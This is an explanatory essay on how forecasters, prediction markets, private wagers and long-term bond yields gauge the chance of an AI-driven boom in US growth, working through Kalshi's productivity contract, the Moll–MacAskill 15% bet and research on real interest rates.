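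The extreme scenario is already circulating as if it were a forecast. In October 2026, Clark told an audience at the IMF and World Bank meetings that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, according to *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* in the Financial Express. The article explains that the figure is not a prediction, but it also says that AI would perform almost all knowledge work in this scenario, whereas the share in the technical report is slightly less than half.

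Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much faster it will make their work. When Korinek and colleagues put the median answers into the model, GDP in 2030 was about 10% higher than without AI. That would add nearly three percentage points a year to growth from mid-2026. In Karger and colleagues' survey, members of the public forecast growth directly and expected total growth of only 2.4% a year for 2025 to 2029. The surveys took place months apart with different people, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the method matters. People may expect a lot from AI without working out what it implies for growth, or the model may overstate the growth those expectations imply.

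### Who expects what

Cunningham's collection contains 14 estimates from March 2023 to September 2025 of how much AI could add to yearly growth. Ten of them, from academic economists, the OECD, the IMF, Goldman Sachs and similar institutions, are no higher than 1.5 percentage points. Two more are 2.5 and 2.8 points, and the last two are Korinek and Suh's 18 points and GATE's 30. The low and high estimates differ partly because they address different questions. Most of the low ones calculate the savings on current tasks from AI much like today's, while the two highest assume that AI eventually takes over nearly all work.

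Even the low estimates depend heavily on how much work AI affects. The lowest is by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who assumed that 20% of tasks were exposed to AI and that companies could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. A 27% saving on labour costs in those tasks, adjusted for labour's share of total costs, raises productivity by at most 0.71% over the decade. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek made a similar calculation in 2023. They assumed that AI would make cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work was 60% of the economy, so output would rise by 18%. The savings per task are similar in both calculations, but the share of work affected is 13 times as large in the second.

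Leaders and employees of AI companies are the main source of double-digit predictions. According to OODA Loop, Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* mentions 30% and beyond. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. The article that OODA Loop introduces treats this as growth of 100% a year, but two doublings over the decade would require only 15% a year. Elon Musk's near-term prediction is more modest; The Korea Times reports that he expects American growth to double to more than 4% next year.

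AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) calculated that the highest and lowest published forecasts differ by nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. People who work in AI may know more about what is coming, but they also gain if investors believe in a boom, and those who expect one are more likely to join the industry. Academic economists may be too slow to react. Hindustan Times reports that few of them study AI and that the field's centre is moving away from universities. Even so, the AI specialists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave a median forecast of only 5.3% for the late 2040s under rapid progress, so the industry's best-known predictions are a poor guide to what people in the field typically expect.

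Some economists have worked on both kinds of forecast. Chad Jones co-wrote both the paper in which AI adds 4% to output by 2040 and Anthropic's report, in which the extreme scenario adds 32% by 2030. The two results are compatible because the report shows what would follow from its assumptions without estimating how likely they are.

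## Contracts and wagers on growth that settle by 2033

Several bets on American growth should settle by early 2034, whereas forecasts for the late 2040s can't be checked for another twenty years. Traders on Kalshi are betting on productivity growth from 2026 to 2031. A small group that includes the economist Ben Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill has bet on whether output per person will rise by 15% within a single year. Brynjolfsson's bet with Gordon on productivity in the 2020s has about three years left.

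### Kalshi's contract on American productivity

The Kalshi contract covers output per hour worked in US nonfarm businesses, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes as an index. Kalshi will calculate the compound annual growth rate between the index's 2026 and 2031 figures. Only those two years count, so growth can fall below a threshold in some years and still exceed it on average. Average growth above 2% requires a rise of more than 10.4% over the five years, and average growth above 2.5% requires more than 13.1%.

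On 18 November 2026, Kalshi's page showed a 60% chance of growth above 2% a year and a 36% chance of growth above 2.5%, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi Gives 60% Odds to U.S. Productivity Growth Above 2% a Year* (2026). Together these prices imply a 24% chance of growth between the two thresholds. If that probability is spread evenly, the median is

2.0% + 0.5 × (60 − 50) ÷ (60 − 36) = 2.2%

Tyler Cowen had given the same figure the day before. Prices of long-dated contracts are usually distorted towards 50%, but this has little effect on the median, where the probability is already 50%. Correcting both prices with Le's slope for financial contracts changes them to about 62% and 33% but leaves the median at 2.2%.

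The table compares this median with the BLS figures that EconoTimes reports.

| Period | Yearly productivity growth |
|---|---|
| Since the start of 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier | 2.1% |
| 2026 to 2031, median implied by Kalshi | 2.2% |

Kalshi presents the market as a question about whether AI will lift productivity, but the median matches both the long-run average and the pace since 2019, so traders could arrive at it by assuming no change. Growth would fall below both thresholds if it returned to its 2007 to 2019 pace, and exceed both if it returned to the pace of the decade to 2005, over 2.8% a year. An AI boost of 0.8 points, the top of the IMF's range, would lift growth from 1.5% to 2.3%. The contract on growth above 2% could therefore pay out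 because of AI, or because the economy returned to its long-run average for other reasons.

Professional forecasters are more cautious than Kalshi's traders. Their median forecast for productivity growth over the next ten years rose from 1.3% in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026 (Kishor 2026, *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*). Both groups can be right, since growth of 2.2% for five years and 1.4% for the next five would average 1.8%. But most forecasters probably don't expect that pattern, and they may be giving more weight to the slow years before 2019.

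EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports a higher forecast from the economist Gad Levanon, who expects GDP to grow 3% to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession. Unless Americans work many more hours, most of that growth would have to come from productivity, so someone who shared this view might think 36 cents is a low price for growth above 2.5%. But the contract makes no exception for a recession, so a buyer would need to allow for one.

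Labour productivity can also rise without improvements in technology. Kalshi gives the example of a worker who makes ten widgets an hour with one machine and twenty with two. Productivity also rises if companies replace workers with AI without producing more. If output per hour grew by 5% a year while total hours fell by 3%, output would grow by only about 2%. Traders who bet on high productivity could then win even though GDP grew at its usual pace.

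### What the prices leave open

The two prices are enough to estimate the median, but they hardly limit the chance of a boom. A bell curve that fits both has a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The same two prices would also result from a 10% chance of an AI boom in which productivity grows by 10% a year, if growth otherwise follows a bell curve centred on 2.1% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

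| | Bell curve alone | With a 10% chance of a boom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of growth above 2% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of growth above 2.5% | 36% | 36% |
| Chance of growth above 5% | 0.03% | 10% |
| Median | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Mean | 2.2% | 2.9% |

The prices are consistent with any chance from zero to 36% that growth exceeds 5%. Both contracts would also pay the same $1 whether growth was 1.5% for four years and then 15% for one year, or a steady 2.6%.

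A contract on growth above 5% would address the question more directly, but its price would be harder to trust. If Kalshi pays 3.25% interest and traders could earn 4% elsewhere, someone certain that such growth won't happen would still pay only about 96 cents for NO. YES could therefore trade at 3 cents, a hundred times the probability from the bell curve, even if nearly everyone thought it worthless.

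EconoTimes does not report how much money traders have put into the 2031 contract, but a related Kalshi contract suggests the amount could be small. In early June 2026, traders had staked about $27,000 on whether year-over-year productivity growth would exceed 3% in any quarter of 2026, according to *Will U.S. nonfarm productivity year-over-year growth exceed 3%*, a page on ClearMarket, which collects prices from several exchanges. In a market of that size, one trader with a few thousand dollars might move the price by several points. The 2031 contract also takes much longer to settle, which usually puts traders off.

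The brokerage Robinhood offers contracts on US GDP growth, but only for 2031. In an undated snapshot of *US real GDP growth in 2031*, contracts on growth of 2.1% to 2.5% cost 15 cents, those on 1.6% to 2.0% cost 12 cents, and those on zero or negative growth cost 10 cents. The four ranges from 1.1% to 3.0% together cost 45 cents, so the prices imply a slightly better than even chance that growth will fall outside them. A wide spread makes sense because a recession or a rebound can outweigh the trend in a single year. The contracts settle only on the first official estimate for 2031, so a boom that began in 2028 and ended in 2030 would not affect settlement.

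### The 15% wager

The wager between Moll and MacAskill is on a much more extreme outcome. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Moll, 2026) gives the terms the participants agreed on the social media site X on 15 and 16 August. One side wins if US real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its earlier peak within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. The wager was originally three separate bets.

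| Bets on 15% growth | Bets against it |
|---|---|
| William MacAskill, $10,000 | Ben Moll, $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie, $25,000 | Andrew Ho, $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen, $25,000 | Andrew Ho, $100,000 |
| Total, $60,000 | Total, $240,000 |

The stakes seem to have grown since then. EconoTimes reported on 9 November, citing the economist Arnold Kling, that Moll would pay $80,000 if he lost and receive $20,000 if he won, the same four-to-one odds as in the August terms. According to Kling, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was on MacAskill's side, and the economist Robin Hanson, an early advocate of prediction markets, was on Moll's. Perhaps Patel matched MacAskill's $10,000 and Moll doubled his own stake, but neither Patel nor Hanson appears in the August terms.

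Let p be the probability that the 15% rise happens. MacAskill's original bet breaks even when

p × $40,000 = (1 − p) × $10,000

which gives p = 20%. Someone who cares only about expected dollars should join MacAskill if they put the chance above 20%, and Moll if they put it below. The odds do not mean that anyone believes 20%. Moll would expect to gain $9,500 if he thought the chance was 1% and $7,500 if he thought it was 5%, so accepting the bet hardly distinguishes between those views.

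The break-even point also changes if money is worth less in a boom. If a dollar is worth half as much to the participants in a world of 15% growth as it is otherwise, MacAskill's possible $40,000 gain counts as $20,000, and the break-even probability rises to 33%. But an AI boom could also push down wages, and someone who depended on a salary might then value the winnings more. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, so their value depends on how useful the money would be to that charity during a boom.

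In May 2025, Manifold traders gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 30% in a year before 2035. A 15% rise in the United States is a much lower bar, so a trader who believed that price would probably have found the odds attractive enough to bet against Moll, despite the slightly earlier deadline. The experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues would mostly have sided with Moll. The upper end of the AI specialists' range was 9.3%, even for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok also sided with Moll but did not join the bet.

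### How the earlier-peak clause works

Like Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, the clause about an earlier peak stops a recovery from counting as a boom. Suppose GDP per person falls from a peak of 100 to 85 in a deep recession, then climbs back to 99 a year later. It has grown by 16.5% in a year but is still slightly below its peak. The terms require GDP per person in the new quarter to be at least 15% above the highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier, so in this example it would have to reach 115.

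Earlier bettors used a similar clause. Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders bet on whether gross world product would exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak by 2043, according to *Explosive Growth Bet*, a post by the economist Bryan Caplan on the blog Bet On It. The side betting on explosive growth also wins if world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its own earlier peak. This second condition could help if GDP statistics missed much of a boom's value, since statisticians can measure energy use without judging how much products have improved since last year. However, a boom that relied on more efficient machines might satisfy neither condition.

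Moll and MacAskill's terms use quarterly data, which makes the target easier to reach than calendar-year data would. Suppose output per person is flat until mid-2030, rises steadily by 15% by mid-2031, and is then flat again. That would meet the condition, even though average output per person in 2031 would be only 11% higher than in 2030. A single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 15% would not be enough, because it would raise output per person by only about 3.6%.

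The remaining terms cover other possible disputes. Only human beings count toward the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems, which would lower output per person. The terms specify the exact series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that publishes American GDP. If a release shows a rise of between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties will wait for the agency's third estimate for that quarter. Later revisions cannot reopen the bet. If the agency abandons the series or the result is otherwise unclear, a neutral arbiter, whom the parties have not yet chosen, will decide the outcome.

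Argentina's GDP-linked securities show why such details matter, but a dispute over methods is less likely to affect the wager. Argentina reported growth within 0.3 points of what its contract required, whereas American output per person normally grows by about 2% a year, far below the wager's target. A half-point revision would matter only if the economy were already booming, as in the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, in which total GDP growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. After subtracting population growth, growth in output per person might fall just short of the target.

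Moll could win even if AI had a large effect on growth. Four years of 10% growth would be an extraordinary boom by American standards, raising output per person by 46%, but he would still win. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas suggest 4–5% growth as a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, which is at least double the usual rate. A MacAskill win would be much more informative, because it is hard to think of anything except AI that could lift American output so far above its earlier peak in one year.

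### The Brynjolfsson and Gordon bet

Brynjolfsson is now well ahead in his bet with Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year over the 2020s. On the closest official measure, the BLS figures in EconoTimes, growth from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 averaged 2.2% a year. That covers six and three-quarter years of the decade, and the growth needed over the remaining three and a quarter is

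1.018^10 ÷ 1.022^6.75 − 1 = 3.2%

or about 1.0% a year. Even the slow pace of 2007 to 2019, 1.5% a year, would be enough. Gordon needs a sharp slowdown or a large downward revision to the data. The most recent revision went the other way, when the BLS raised its estimate for 2025 from 2.1% to 2.3%. It is due to publish revised figures for the third quarter of 2026 on 8 December, but a change of a few tenths of a point in one quarter's annual rate would barely affect the decade's average.

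The bell curve that fits Kalshi's prices gives about a 7% chance that productivity growth will average less than 1.0% a year from 2026 to 2031, which is a rough guide to Gordon's chance of winning. The remaining part of the bet is shorter than that period, so bad luck could have more effect, and his chance may be somewhat higher. Still, this estimate gives Brynjolfsson a much better chance than the 66% that Metaculus forecasters gave him. An undated copy of Manifold's *Will 2020s US productivity average over 1.8%* shows 58%, but people had traded only 30 units of play money there.

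The result will be weak evidence about which of them understood AI better, because productivity growth sped up while AI investment was still small. If productivity growth fell to 1.2% for the rest of the decade, Brynjolfsson would still win, even though the slowdown would have come just as businesses were adopting AI.

### Stakes, participants and settlement

| | Kalshi contract | 15% wager | Brynjolfsson and Gordon |
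|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Productivity growth, 2026 to 2031 | Largest one-year rise in GDP per person above its earlier peak, by the end of 2033 | Average productivity growth in the 2020s |
| Stakes | Each trader chooses | $300,000 in total in August 2026 | At least $200 each, for charity |
| Participants | Any number of traders | Five in August 2026 | Two |
| Odds | Change with trading | 4 to 1 | Even |
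| Who holds the money | Kalshi | The bettors | Long Bets |
| Who settles it | Kalshi, from BLS data | The bettors or an arbiter, from BEA data | Long Bets |
| Expected settlement | Early 2032 | Early 2034, or sooner if growth reaches 15% | Early 2030 |

Kalshi's advantage is that its price can change when people learn something new. If productivity grew by 4% in both 2027 and 2028, traders would raise the odds of growth above 2%, and anyone could see by how much. The wager's odds were fixed at four to one when a few people accepted them in August 2026, so later news would be reflected only if others made new bets at different odds.

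The lack of escrow helps explain why Moll could offer those odds. If he had paid $40,000 into an account that earned no interest, he would have received $50,000 in early 2034 if he won. Even if he were certain to win, that would be a return of 3.0% a year, when he could earn 4% elsewhere. Instead, the participants keep their money and rely on one another's reputations. They also adjust the stakes for inflation, so the real value of a win doesn't depend on how long it takes.

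Under this arrangement, the loser might not pay. If MacAskill thought there was a 10% chance of not receiving his winnings, his break-even probability would rise from 20% to about 22%. People who bet on fast growth face the larger risk, because their opponents would owe them four times as much as they would owe if they lost. Betting publicly gives well-known people some protection, but strangers could not easily do the same. Kalshi solves this problem by collecting the money in advance, so it has to pay interest to make long contracts attractive.

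The wager has the most carefully written settlement terms of the three, but the participants would have to agree on an arbiter after a dispute had begun, when each side would know which arbiter might favour it. Kalshi and Long Bets avoid this problem by judging outcomes themselves. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern knew of no complaints about how Long Bets had judged its few finished bets.

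### Why few offers find takers

Few predictions on Long Bets have become bets. The Long Now Foundation, a charity that promotes long-term thinking, launched the site in 2002. Anyone can publish a prediction for $50, and it becomes a bet if a challenger agrees to match the predictor's stake. In February 2017, Gwern counted 29 bets and about 207 predictions without a challenger, some of them too vague or silly for anyone to accept. Excluding Warren Buffett's bet of about $1 million, the bets still running totaled only $41,800.

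Gwern also thought about 41 of the open predictions were worth betting against, but few if any of the people who had made them accepted the bets Gwern offered. Many of them may have been less confident than they sounded. People who offer even odds should expect to be right at least half the time, but of the predictions whose dates had passed, more than three times as many had turned out false as true. Many public forecasts of an AI boom may also come from people who would not bet money on them.

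Even a confident forecaster had financial reasons to stay away. Long Bets invested the stakes cautiously and kept half of any growth for the foundation. Gwern assumed that the money would grow by 3% a year, compared with 7% in shares. For someone who only wanted to raise as much as possible for charity, a bet lasting t years was worthwhile if

2 × p × 1.03^t > 1.07^t

where p is the chance of winning. The minimum is 54% for two years, 73% for ten and 89% for fifteen. Beyond 18 years, even certainty isn't enough. On these figures, a ten-year bet like the one on productivity made financial sense for both sides only if Brynjolfsson and Gordon had each been at least 73% sure of winning. They may have had other reasons, such as drawing attention to the argument.

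Buffett's bet shows how much it matters how the stakes are invested. In 2008 he bet Ted Seides, of the investment firm Protégé Partners, that an index of American shares would beat a group of hedge funds over ten years. According to Gwern, Buffett did not let Long Bets hold the money. The initial $640,000 went into a US Treasury bond, which was worth $1 million by 2012, and then into shares of Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway. Seides conceded in 2017. Buffett's figures, cited by Gwern, show that $1 million put into the share index at the start would have grown to about $1.85 million by February of that year. Even a winning bet could therefore bring a charity little more than ordinary investment would.

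Long Bets' requirement of even odds rules out most bets on unlikely events. MacAskill could not have made the 15% wager there unless he thought the chance was above 50%, and someone who thinks an AI boom has a 25% chance can only bet against it. The participants in the wager negotiated their own odds instead, and they agreed within two days of Moll's first proposal on 14 August. But most of the money still came from very few people, with Ho alone supplying two-thirds of the $300,000 at stake.

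## What long-term interest rates say about expected growth

The market for US government debt is much larger than any market in event contracts. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that its prices reflected investors' expectations about transformative AI. People who expect AI to make them much richer within twenty years, or to kill them, have less reason to save now. Either belief would reduce lending and push up real interest rates. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so the three concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI soon.

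They measured real rates with inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. The yield on such a bond is the yearly return, on top of inflation, to someone who holds it until it matures. The US government sells these bonds, called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), with terms of up to 30 years. Unlike GDP-linked securities, TIPS don't pay more when GDP grows. Expected growth affects TIPS yields only by changing the return that people demand before they will lend.

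### The interest-rate rule

Suppose someone consumes an amount c this year and expects to consume c × (1 + g) next year. An extra dollar is worth less to someone who consumes more, and economists usually assume that its value is proportional to 1 ÷ c^σ, where σ measures aversion to uneven consumption. If σ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. People also care a little less about next year than about this year, and the rate of time preference, ρ, measures how much less.

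Someone who lends $1 gives up a dollar of spending now and receives 1 + r dollars next year. Growth reduces the value of each of those dollars by a factor of (1 + g)^σ, and impatience reduces it by a factor of 1 + ρ. The interest has to make up for both, so

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^σ

When the rates are small, this is roughly

r = ρ + σ × g

With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies about 31%. The result depends heavily on σ, which economists usually assume is between 0.5 and 5, according to *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023).

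| Aversion to uneven consumption (σ) | Real rate at 2% growth | Real rate at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 15% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 31% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 71% |

A risk of extinction raises real interest rates, as impatience does. If there is a 1% chance each year that nobody will be alive to collect, lenders want about one percentage point more interest. A very high real rate could therefore mean that investors expect either a boom or a catastrophe. Share prices would be even harder to interpret, because higher interest rates would reduce what future profits are worth today and extinction would make shares worthless.

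### Whether rates have predicted growth

Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. Their fitted line predicted growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade from the American 10-year yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022, and 0.7% from the British yield of −0.2%. The line is based on little independent evidence, because the periods overlap and the four economies tend to move together. The American yields start in 1999, so only those from 1999 to 2002 could be compared with 20 years of later growth.

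Their 2023 paper added a test using the ten-year growth forecasts that Consensus Economics collects. When forecasters expected one percentage point more growth, yields on inflation-linked bonds were about 0.6 points higher. Comparing changes in forecasts with changes in real rates gave an average effect of 0.53 points. If that number is σ, growth of 30% would imply a real rate of about 16%, which would still be extraordinary. But expected growth explained only 21% to 27% of the variation in inflation-linked yields, and 1% in a larger sample that used ordinary bonds. Forecasters did not expect growth near 30% in any of these countries, so applying the result to an AI boom requires extrapolating far beyond the data.

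The rule also works only for long-term rates. Over a year or two, a central bank that raises interest rates slows the economy, so high real rates can come before low growth.

### What the rates of early 2023 ruled out

In autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a yield of −2.4%. The American 30-year real yield rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6% at the end of that year. Chow and colleagues built a model to see what real rates particular AI forecasts would imply. In the model, transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year, and the economy grows by 1.8% a year until it does. If it arrives, there is an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year and a 15% chance that humanity dies out. With no chance of transformative AI, the model gives a real rate of 2.8%.

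| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The share of outcomes that end in extinction has little effect on the rate. In the 45% case, raising that share from 0% to 100% increases the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

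If investors had put the chance of transformative AI by 2027 at 50%, the model's real interest rate would have been almost 16%. Real rates in the data had never exceeded 5%. This is good evidence that investors as a group did not put the chance that high, but much weaker evidence that they did not put it at 10% or 20%.

### Why a 20% chance barely shows

Consider a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years. Its price today is an average of what the payment would be worth in each possible future, weighted by probability. If a boom made everyone enormously rich, the payment would be worth almost nothing to them, but it could not be worth less than nothing. A 20% chance of such a boom therefore lowers the bond's price by at most a fifth. Spread over 30 years, that is a small change in the yield:

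largest increase in yield = −ln(1 − p) ÷ T

Here p is the chance of a boom before the bond matures, and T is the number of years to maturity.

| Chance of a boom before maturity | Largest increase, 30-year bond | Largest increase, 10-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points | 6.9 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points | 23 points |

When future interest rates are uncertain, a bond's yield comes from averaging its possible prices rather than the possible rates. With an 80% chance of a 3% rate and a 20% chance of a 31% rate, the yield would be no more than about 3.7%, whereas averaging the rates gives 8.6%.

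The model Chow and colleagues used stays within the same limit. Their 20% chance is for 2043, but the bond matures about ten years later, by which time the chance is about 30% on their assumptions. Their increase of 1.1 points would be too large for a 20% chance by maturity, but it is below the limit of 1.2 points for a 30% chance.

The size of the boom also has little effect on the yield. One decade of 30% growth would leave people more than 11 times as rich as ordinary growth would. With σ at 1, a 20% chance of such a decade raises the 30-year yield by 0.67 percentage points, and any larger boom would add less than another 0.1. A yield can therefore contain information about the chance of a boom but almost none about its size.

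Ordinary news moves interest rates enough to easily hide a signal this small. In 2022, the American 30-year real yield rose by two percentage points, from −0.4% to 1.6%, nearly three times the largest increase that a 20% chance of a boom could produce. Chow and colleagues thought that inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more likely causes than AI.

### Whether bond investors would get this right

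Chow and colleagues' conclusion assumes that bond prices reflect the available evidence about AI. Their main argument for this assumption is that investors could make a lot of money if prices were wrong. If long-term real rates should be three percentage points higher, US government bonds maturing in more than ten years are overpriced by about $1 trillion, and anyone who knows this can profit by betting against them.

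Chow and colleagues also give examples of market prices revealing surprising facts. After the United States announced its hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose by 461%, while shares in producers of radioactive metals did not move. The economist Armen Alchian correctly inferred from this that the bomb contained lithium. But some people already knew what was in the bomb, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. Chow and colleagues list tests of markets' long-range forecasts as future work.

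A bet against bonds can pay off long before AI changes the economy. A fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds loses about 20% of its value for each percentage point that yields rise. Someone who bet against such bonds at the end of 2022 would have gained roughly 28%, before costs, by August 2026, when the 30-year yield was close to 3%. They would have made that money even if the rise in yields had nothing to do with AI.

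The same trader could also lose money for years before being right, and might run out first. A sudden boom would bring the profit when people needed it least, and sudden extinction would leave no profit. Chow and colleagues reply that someone with these beliefs should borrow and spend now, since a person who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year expects to repay only $5 of a $10 loan. That logic is sound, but banks limit how much anyone can borrow against an ordinary income. A minority who expect AI soon may therefore be unable to borrow enough to move a market of this size.

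Government debt, ageing populations and central banks also move real rates. Chow and colleagues think the effect of 30% growth would far outweigh all of these. That is true if investors are nearly certain of a boom, but a 20% chance of one adds at most 0.7 percentage points, which a change in government borrowing or monetary policy could easily cancel.

Investors could even expect faster growth and accept lower rates. Uncertainty about growth makes people save as a precaution. If growth roughly follows a bell curve with variance V, the rule becomes

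r = ρ + σ × g − ½ × σ² × V

Suppose AI news raises expected growth by one point but also raises its standard deviation from near zero to 10 points. With σ at 2, the higher expected growth adds two points to the real rate, but the added uncertainty subtracts two. New products could also lower the real rate. Nicholas Decker argues in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) that if AI makes goods much better without raising their prices, a dollar will buy more satisfaction later than it does now, which is a reason to save. Chow and colleagues accept that rates might not rise in such a case. They add that rates might also not rise if people care only about how their consumption compares with other people's.

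### A race to save before AI arrives

More saving does not always lower interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) modelled an economy in which AI takes over all human work as soon as it arrives. The wages people used to earn then go to whoever controls the AI, and in the main version of the model, each household's share is proportional to its wealth when AI arrives.

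Every household therefore tries to get richer than the others before AI arrives. Since they all do this, they give up consumption without changing anyone's share of AI labour. At first they save around 80% of everything the economy produces, which pays for so many machines and buildings that the return on them falls. But only this physical capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour, so people will lend money only at an interest rate high enough to make up for getting a smaller share.

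Maresca ran the model with two forecasts of when AI will arrive, one from Ajeya Cotra and one from Metaculus, which puts more weight on the next few years.

| | One-year rate, no race | One-year rate, race | 30-year rate, no race | 30-year rate, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 3.1% | 9.9% | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus forecast | 3.1% | 16.3% | 5.7% | 12.5% |

Maresca admits that a savings rate of 80% is extreme and that real households would respond less. The model also assumes that all households start with equal wealth and agree about AI. Few people are likely to be planning their savings around a share of future AI labour. The model is therefore more useful for showing how expectations could raise rates than for forecasting how far they would rise.

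A year later, Maresca published a model that gives the opposite result. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. In this model, the gains from AI go mainly to people who own risky assets. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may expect to lose their wages, so they save more even though the economy is getting richer. Chow and colleagues had replied to an earlier version of this objection that wealthy investors have more influence on asset prices, so their wish to spend would outweigh other people's wish to save. That reply is less convincing if the wealthy mostly hold shares and other people hold the bonds.

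Maresca wrote, in a passage quoted by Blockworks, that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". That range is so wide that low yields cannot show that investors have dismissed AI unless there is another reason to prefer one model.

### Bond yields around AI releases

Another way to look for investors' beliefs about AI is to watch how yields change when news arrives. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bonds around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average, starting about a week before the release and lasting at least three weeks after it. Yields on inflation-linked and corporate bonds behaved similarly. In the paper's simple model, the fall means that investors lowered their forecasts of growth or came to see extreme outcomes as less likely. Those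 outcomes are "doom", in which people die, and "bliss", in which they already have everything they want. Bond prices can't separate the two because an extra dollar would be worthless in either case.

The latest version of the study, now titled *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, July 2026), has a larger sample of 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. It compares the changes in yields around these releases with those around randomly chosen dates in the same years. In windows of 15 trading days before and after each release, falls this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With 30 days on each side, the figure is 13%, which is not strong evidence. Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, so the longer windows overlap heavily.

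They also divided the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that moved the date earlier and did not change significantly around the other 13. This makes coincidence less likely, but it also makes the finding stranger, since yields fell most when AI seemed to be progressing faster than expected.

Taken literally, the simple model implies that each release reduced expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or reduced the yearly chance of doom or bliss by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points. The first total is hard to believe because professional forecasters raised their ten-year forecasts of American productivity growth between 2023 and 2026. The second is hard to believe because the yearly chance of doom or bliss would have had to start at 2.93%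 or higher, which is about 59% over 30 years. Investors who believed that would hardly have accepted a real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022.

Andrews and Farboodi also find these effects surprisingly large and discuss three other explanations. The first is the shift of wealth in Maresca's second model. In the second, from Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), AI enriches households that are already wealthy. They save a larger share of their income than others, which increases demand for safe assets and lowers interest rates. The third is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The evidence for this is weak, because the price of insurance against an American default did not move consistently around the releases.

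In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, the bond manager PIMCO found a similar pattern. Long-term yields tended to fall around major AI news, including on 43 release days since January 2023. PIMCO suggests that AI may lower real rates in the medium term, through precautionary saving and better government finances, even if it raises growth later. The two studies cover many of the same events, so they don't independently confirm each other.

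If these results are right, investors do respond to AI news, but a rise in real rates could be the wrong thing to look for, because faster AI progress might be lowering yields while also raising expected growth.

### Real yields in 2026

Long-term real yields have risen substantially despite falling around AI releases. The US 30-year real yield rose from a low of −0.44% in November 2021 to 2.72% on 11 June 2026, according to Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026). Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026) reported that it had reached 3.05% by mid-July, the highest since the government resumed selling 30-year TIPS in 2010. It was 2.973% at an auction on 20 August, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026).

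How much of this could come from AI depends on what the yield would be without it. If that were still 1.6%, its level at the end of 2022, the extra 1.4 points would require at least a 34% chance of a boom or extinction by 2056. If it were 2.8%, as in Chow and colleagues' model without AI, a 5% chance could be enough. If it were 3%, none of the increase would be due to AI. Nobody can observe what the yield would be without AI, and economists forecast interest rates poorly even in normal times.

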